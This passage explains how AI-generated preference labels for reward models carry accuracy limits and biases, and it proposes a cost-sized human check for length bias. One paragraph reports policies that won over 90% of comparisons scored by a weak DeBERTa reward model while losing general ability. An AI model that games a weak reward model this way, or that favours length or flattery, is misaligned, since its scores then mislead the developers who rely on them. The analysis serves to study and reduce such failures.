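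However, the accuracies are too high for ordinary human labels. The agreement ceiling for OpenAI's summary data is at most about 83%, so 88% accuracy means the labels Xu and colleagues treat as human are more consistent than the annotators' original choices, perhaps because someone cleaned them or a model produced them. Real annotators make more errors, so correcting AI labels to the same standard would probably take more than 6% or 7%.

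How the researchers used the human labels also greatly affected accuracy. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. When they counted each human label only once and kept the doubtful AI labels, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% without any human labels. A few thousand corrections have little effect if far more wrong AI labels stay in the training set.

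### When the labelling model's biases carry over

If a language model favours long or confident answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to favour them too. Consistent with this, the accuracy of the version of RLTHF without human labels stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% for five rounds, so the reward model couldn't find GPT-4o's mistakes by itself.

A weak labelling model can do worse damage. Oh and colleagues used a small reward model, DeBERTa, both to label pairs and to score the trained policies. The policies often won more than 90% of the comparisons DeBERTa scored, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With a stronger reward model from Skywork, win rates were 50% to 60%, but the policies lost less of their general ability.

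Human labels are also biased. Lambert notes that a response's opening words, length, formatting or flattery can sway people. Replacing people with a language model may therefore exchange one set of biases for another. Using several language models helps if their biases differ, so Liu and colleagues combine verdicts from several models. They also show the two responses in random order. Combining verdicts doesn't remove biases that all the models share.

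A developer can look for such biases by having people and the AI label the same 1,000 pairs. If people pick the longer response in 55% of pairs and the AI picks it in 70%, the AI favours length more than people do, and the developer can have people label the pairs whose responses differ in length. At $0.50 per human label, the check costs $500, the same as 50,000 AI labels.
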